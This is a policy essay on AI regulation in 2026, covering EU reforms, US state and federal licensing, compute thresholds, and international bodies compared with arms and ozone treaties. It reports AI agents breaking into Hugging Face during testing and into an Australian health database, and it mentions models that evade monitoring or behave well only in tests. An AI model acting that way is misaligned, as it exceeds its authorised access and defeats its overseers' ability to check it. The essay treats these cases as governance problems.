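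Under the Omnibus, supervision will also change. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will supervise systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. National authorities keep some areas, including police, border control, courts and financial institutions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the amendments that enlarge the AI Office's role. Central supervision makes sense for a chatbot that one company builds and sells in 27 countries, since 27 regulators would otherwise have to examine the same product.

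Legislators could still deal with one recent harm by banning a particular use. Image models had made it easy to produce fake nude pictures of real people, so the Omnibus banned AI systems for making them, along with systems for making child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists 2 December 2026 as the date the bans took effect. Abusers made such pictures by hand before AI, and legislators do not need a theory of general-purpose models to ban a use they can already identify.

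### Would more inspectors be enough?

Mueller would leave AI in medicine to the FDA and doctors, and Narayanan and Kapoor would divide oversight among several regulators. There is a good case for this, because a medical regulator knows how much harm a missed tumour can do and how doctors are likely to use a warning, while a specialist in AI models may know neither. A mistake that is harmless in a marketing email can be fatal in a prescription. If sector regulators fail because they have too few staff, that is not a new problem, and governments can hire more.

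The usual objection to relying on rules for particular uses is that each sector regulator sees only part of a general model's use. Suppose a model makes a certain serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and 20 regulators each check 1,000 decisions in their own sectors. Each regulator has less than a 1% chance of seeing the mistake twice, and would probably dismiss a single case as bad luck. If they pooled their checks, they would have a 59% chance of seeing it at least twice, and two similar failures in unrelated sectors would suggest that the model was at fault. A shared register of failures would therefore help more than extra staff at each agency. Regulators could keep such a register under ordinary law, so general AI amplifies this part of the problem rather than creating a new one.

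A model can also do harm before it is put to any use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were taking a test, and there was no patient, borrower or claimant for a sector regulator to protect. Even the EU AI Act's rules for models may miss such cases, because the Act mostly exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. This problem is at least partly new, since even fully enforcing every sector's rules would not address it. The remedy need not be new, because governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, whether or not anyone plans to sell a product.

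### American states and the White House

California's SB 53 was the first US state law to regulate frontier AI developers specifically. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which partly fills the gap in European law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

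New York and Illinois have followed. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration under its RAISE Act. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| State law | Main duties on large developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
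| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model. The federal government came closer to that on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order telling national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers could then volunteer to have unreleased models assessed and give the government access up to 30 days before release. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the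 same section still creates a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory scheme would need.

Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary". Within two weeks the government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Anthropic withdrew the model and restored it on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a licensing regime in all but name. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October,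 reached the same conclusion.

The federal scheme has the advantage of testing what a model can do, so a developer can't avoid it by training efficiently or by claiming to have no particular use in mind. However, the test is secret, and the government reportedly finished the wider framework in early August without publishing it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company cannot tell in advance whether its model will pass, and a court would struggle to decide whether officials had treated two companies alike. Secret rules are an old problem in government, and Congress could correct this one by requiring published criteria and a right of appeal, as it does for drugs.

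### A line drawn in operations

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites one of Kaplan's colleagues. A commenter on the post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26.

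In California, a company that has trained one model above the 10^26 line still has to publish a safety framework, but the duties to describe a new model and report incidents apply only to models that cross the line. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that reliance on this line had left the Hugging Face attack outside the rules, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Lowering the line might not have been enough to cover the attack, because California's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers some models that deceive their developers to get round controls.

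Europe's lower threshold covers more models. One trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls below California's threshold but is five times Europe's. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers in the United States too. But any fixed threshold becomes outdated as methods improve and the same model takes fewer operations to train. At the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, so cutting the American threshold tenfold would make up for only two years of progress. The chemicals regulators don't have this difficulty, because a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 2007.

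A low compute threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 about $140 million. Many start-ups can raise the smaller sum. Legislators can address this by adding a second condition, such as California's revenue test. They can cover efficient models that fall below the threshold by letting a regulator add them individually, as the Commission can. Officials can then use the threshold to decide which models to examine first, and use tests to judge how dangerous they are.

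*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes measuring a company's total computing instead of individual training runs. Each company would log all its computing by purpose, and auditors would check what share went into making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company that slows down cuts that share from 66% to 20% and uses more of its chips to serve customers. A developer could not avoid a limit on this share by splitting one large run into several small ones, but it could try to disguise research as other work. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand serious cheating, though they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

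### The laboratories ask for limits

By the autumn of 2026 the leading companies were asking for stricter rules than any legislature had passed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in development as neither feasible nor desirable but wants to slow it down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would have Congress require five things, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

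- A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
- Testing by government or licensed outsiders, with power for the government to block a release, an internal use or a training run.
- Independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have.
- A waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors.
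- Some control over how fast AI advances across the industry.

Most of these duties begin before a model has customers, so they would cover the kind of testing that went wrong in July. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself. The difference makes sense because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, and Amodei argues that only a law can bind them all. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Any law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

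On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The nearest precedent may be the US export rule of the 1990s that capped encryption keys at 40 bits. Unlike the length of a key, which anyone could check, the gap between a machine's intelligence and a person's has no agreed measure.

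OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but objects that loss ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index of abilities, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the next model they help to build.

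David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Risk assessments and resident evaluators are fixed costs that a company with one family of models can absorb but a firm with dozens of small custom models cannot. In October he had warned that a bill drafted by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that he put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold. Most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth of 10^27, so the threshold is closer to the frontier than he suggests.

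McCandlish replies that a lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than its rivals', because Anthropic trains more efficiently. That does not answer the charge, since a rule can cost Anthropic more in total and still do more harm to a small competitor. Applying the rule only to companies above a certain revenue would answer more of it. European guidelines also spare most firms that adapt someone else's model, because they treat a firm as the model's developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially open-weight ones, because users can remove their safeguards. An exemption broad enough to satisfy Sacks would leave many of those models covered only by laws on how people use them.

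## What international institutions can and cannot handle

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can outlaw such intrusions, but it has no right to inspect OpenAI's laboratory in San Francisco. Governments have created several international bodies to deal with AI since 2023, but all of them depend on the consent of the countries and companies concerned.

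### Powers to study, recommend, inspect and enforce

An international body may study a problem, recommend what governments should do, check whether they are doing it, or enforce a rule against a government that refuses. Few bodies can do all of these. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, sends inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium, but it must leave sanctions to the UN Security Council.

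| Body | Study | Recommend | Inspect | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Governments exchange views | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | On testing methods | Only if a developer agrees | No |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | No | Yes, to its members | No | Only through national law |
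| US–China dialogue | No | The two governments exchange views | No | No |
| UN Security Council | Hears experts | Yes | Could order it | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes |

The General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both bodies, told him that governments can review the two bodies' powers only in 2027 or 2028.

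The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. Its purpose overlaps with that of the UN panel, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

The network of safety institutes began with a commitment by ten countries and the European Union at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. China was not among them. Members compare ways of testing models, and some, such as Britain's AISI, test models themselves. But no treaty gives them the right to test models, and a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

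The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights and that people can challenge serious harm. Governments may choose how to deal with private companies and need not apply the treaty to national security. The treaty creates no inspectors, and if the imaginary benefit office refused someone's claim, she would still have to go to her own country's courts.

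Talks between the United States and China involve fewer countries but matter more, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement included this. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed on the narrower principle that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither that agreement nor the one Bessent described included a way to verify compliance.

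### What the companies asked for in New York

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at its first meeting specifically on the dangers of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

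Their requests were fairly specific. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, agree on tests for misuse and loss of control, and find ways to verify one another's promises. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against leaving powerful AI to a few companies and countries.

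Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, accepted the companies' warnings but not their excuse that competition forces them to hurry. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." This is a fair reply to companies that ask governments to restrain them, though a company that slows down alone still loses ground to its rivals.

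Governments disagreed about the remedy. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted open-source models and criticised countries that form technology blocs. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) adds that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

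Two days earlier, Norway and Finland had proposed something closer to an inspectorate. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes certain levels of capability. The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at first, and 32 countries had signed by late November. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

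### Paris, Bridgetown and a divided vote

The agreements that followed were voluntary. On 9 November, France launched the Paris Call with five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that the agreement sets no shared limits on risk and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

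Two weeks later the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Its organisers had excluded military uses from the agenda and did not plan to negotiate an agreement. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework under discussion, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries some computing power.

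allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, at the close, UN secretary-general António Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he asked governments to complete the framework within a year and add independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them to act.

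A vote on 25 November suggested how hard that will be. A UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in discussing civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies, while the EU said it prejudged a separate UN process. Norway voted against the draft two months after proposing a new international institution. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many countries want AI rules, but it shows that even countries that want them may not accept one another's texts.

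### More money, many bodies, one treaty or none

Some people think the existing bodies would be enough if governments used and funded them. Rebecca Finlay, who helps lead the UN dialogue's work on safe AI, argues in the title and summary of her September article in *Fortune* that governments already have the plan they need. Funding is short, however. Gill said that rich countries have 500 computer-security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

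More money would help a hospital in Zambia recover from an attack, whether a narrow program or a general AI system carried it out. It would not help the UN learn what a company was training, because an inspector would need permission that no existing AI body can compel.

Others prefer many overlapping bodies. In 2011 the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a loose group of institutions could handle climate change better than one comprehensive treaty, because willing countries could act without waiting for the rest and adapt as they learned. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applies a similar idea to AI. She told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle whatever they can at home and leave cross-border problems, such as monitoring incidents, to the UN.

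Oweke objects in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the present patchwork can create or worsen cross-border harm. Suppose one agent breaks into computers in six countries, and each country defines a reportable incident differently. Three countries might record it, and none would know how far it had spread. A common definition, which Bengio asked the Security Council for, would solve much of this without a new organisation. A patchwork is harder to defend when one country can undo everyone else's work by staying out, as the United States or China could if the aim were to limit the most capable models.

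The Millennium Project's 2023 collection of expert views was part of a longer effort to prepare for AGI. In 2025 the project's director, Jerome Glenn, chaired a panel that recommended a UN convention on AGI, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, and a study of whether to create a UN agency for it. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland and the UN's human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation that inspects chemical plants for weapons.

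Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation apply to any treaty that restricts who can have AI, but not to sharing incident reports. The Trump administration also opposes global control, but for different reasons. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan associated international efforts with "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese influence. The administration would rather set standards by exporting American technology. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that a State Department official offered partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative.

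### What made earlier agreements work

Governments have found it easier to control dangerous technologies when outsiders could see violations, when few producers had to change, and when the most powerful countries wanted an agreement.

| Subject | Could outsiders see violations? | Few producers? | Did the great powers want it? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Often, but not at secret sites | Yes | Yes, mainly for other countries | 25 years from the first bomb to a treaty in force (1945–1970) |
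| Chemical weapons ban | Mostly only by inspection | Few stockpiles, thousands of factories | Yes, as the Cold War ended | 82 years from the first large gas attack (1915–1997) |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Yes, in the air | Yes | Yes | 15 years from the first scientific warning (1974–1989) |
| Civil aviation | Yes, at foreign airports | Few makers of large aircraft, many airlines | Most did, but the Soviet Union joined only in 1970 | 44 years from the first powered flight (1903–1947) |
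| Narrow AI | Rarely | No | Not for their own police and armies | No weapons treaty after 12 years of talks |
| General AI | Large data centres, but not what they compute | At first | The US does not | Unknown |

Nuclear inspectors work much like auditors. A country declares its nuclear material, and they check whether any is missing. This is hardest in plants that handle large amounts. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms for a first bomb, so 80 would be enough for ten. Cameras and seals reduce the risk, but only at sites the inspectors know about. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme, and the IAEA then sought wider powers of access.

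The safeguards did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together during the Cold War, because it let them keep their own weapons while discouraging others from building any. Rivals may therefore cooperate more readily on AI threats from third parties, such as terrorists who want help with a biological weapon, than on limits to their own laboratories. Amodei's request for a ban on AI-designed biological weapons fits that pattern.

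Chemical weapons are a closer parallel to general-purpose models, because the same substance can have harmless and deadly uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but can also kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, and requires makers of listed chemicals to declare them and admit inspectors. It therefore regulates both purpose and producers, as European law now does for AI. Its inspectors follow procedures that protect trade secrets, which would matter to AI companies.

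Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been reluctant to use their strongest power, which is to demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. None did so in the treaty's first 28 years. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the UN inquiry that was identifying those responsible. More inspectors would not have helped, because the inquiry had already found evidence against Syria and a great power was protecting the Syrian government.

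The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had better conditions. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits as it worked on substitutes. Air monitoring can also detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

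The protocol also shows one way to keep thresholds from becoming outdated. Its members can speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. An AI treaty could let governments revise a computing threshold the same way, though they would have to do so far more often.

Civil aviation shows how countries can enforce standards without a powerful central body. The UN's aviation agency sets safety standards and audits governments, but it cannot fine them. Other governments apply the pressure instead: the United States stops airlines from adding US flights if their home regulators fall short, and the EU bans unsafe carriers. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for AI, in which countries would refuse trade in AI with any country whose regulator fell below an international standard. This would put pressure on developers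 that wanted foreign customers, but it would do less about a powerful model that a company used only inside its own laboratory.

### What these institutions failed to do about narrow AI

International bodies have already had a chance to control narrow AI in weapons and surveillance. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014. In 2019 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called machines that can kill without human involvement "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant", and he later asked for a binding treaty by 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts were still working towards a treaty in November 2026. The talks require consensus, so any military power that wants such weapons can block a ban.

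Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, told reporters in an account published by AsiaOne that a Russian drone seems to have chosen a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians in August 2026. An inspector would struggle to prove that the drone chose its own target, because such a drone can look exactly like one with a human pilot, and a software update can turn one into the other.

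International institutions struggle to limit state surveillance, even when people know about the cameras, because the governments that would have to obey the rules benefit from breaking them. In 2021 UNESCO's member states, including China, unanimously adopted a recommendation that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The same year, the UN's human rights office called for a moratorium on selling and using high-risk AI systems. Neither text had any means of enforcement, and China's police still use facial recognition widely.

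Existing international law has worked better where national courts enforce it. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to predict welfare fraud. No AI treaty existed, but the judges could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, and they found that SyRI violated its right to privacy. But a court can correct only the systems that somebody brings before it, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was still unfolding at the time of the ruling.

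These problems count as amplified rather than new, because a ban with inspections, or an independent court, would help if governments accepted it. Their refusal gives little reason to hope that they will accept much more intrusive inspections of general AI.

### What would be harder about general AI

In one respect general AI should be easier to inspect than narrow AI. Thousands of companies can make a face recogniser, but only a few can afford the largest training runs, which need data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips in those buildings. They would have more trouble finding out whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers, unless the company let them examine its records.

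This advantage may not last. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated. The same model would take about 400 chips after five years and fewer than two after ten. The Montreal Protocol took effect 15 years after the first warning. A treaty on that timetable could still cover the most advanced AI of its time, but not every model that had been dangerous when negotiations began.

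A finished model is also much easier to hide than a bomb. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable disk. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing plutonium by comparing the amount on hand with records, but a similar check would not reveal that a thief had copied a model, because the original would still be there. If a developer publishes the model, as China encourages, authorities can no longer contain it by confiscating copies.

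Inspectors could also test the model itself, but if it behaved well only during tests, they would reach the wrong conclusion, as would the auditors of the fully automated benefit office. Sending more inspectors would not help, so this part of the problem would be new.

Governments might still accept more international limits on general AI than they have on surveillance or weapons, because a government gains from watching its opponents but not from an AI system that escapes everyone's control. The response to Chernobyl is an encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by October a treaty was in force that required countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose effects might cross a border. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the treaty, which didn't require any country to give up weapons.

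A treaty on AI incidents could follow that model, though it would not limit what anyone builds. Altman, Amodei, Delangue, Bengio and Guterres have all asked for some form of incident reporting, and the United States has accepted a channel with China while rejecting global governance. Under such a treaty, Australia would have learned about the intrusion into its database sooner if OpenAI had known about it.

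International oversight would be harder where general AI serves the government that controls it. A president with an army of obedient machines would have as much reason to keep inspectors out as any government has had to protect its surveillance. If the president's country also had a veto in the Security Council, no international body could compel it to admit inspectors.
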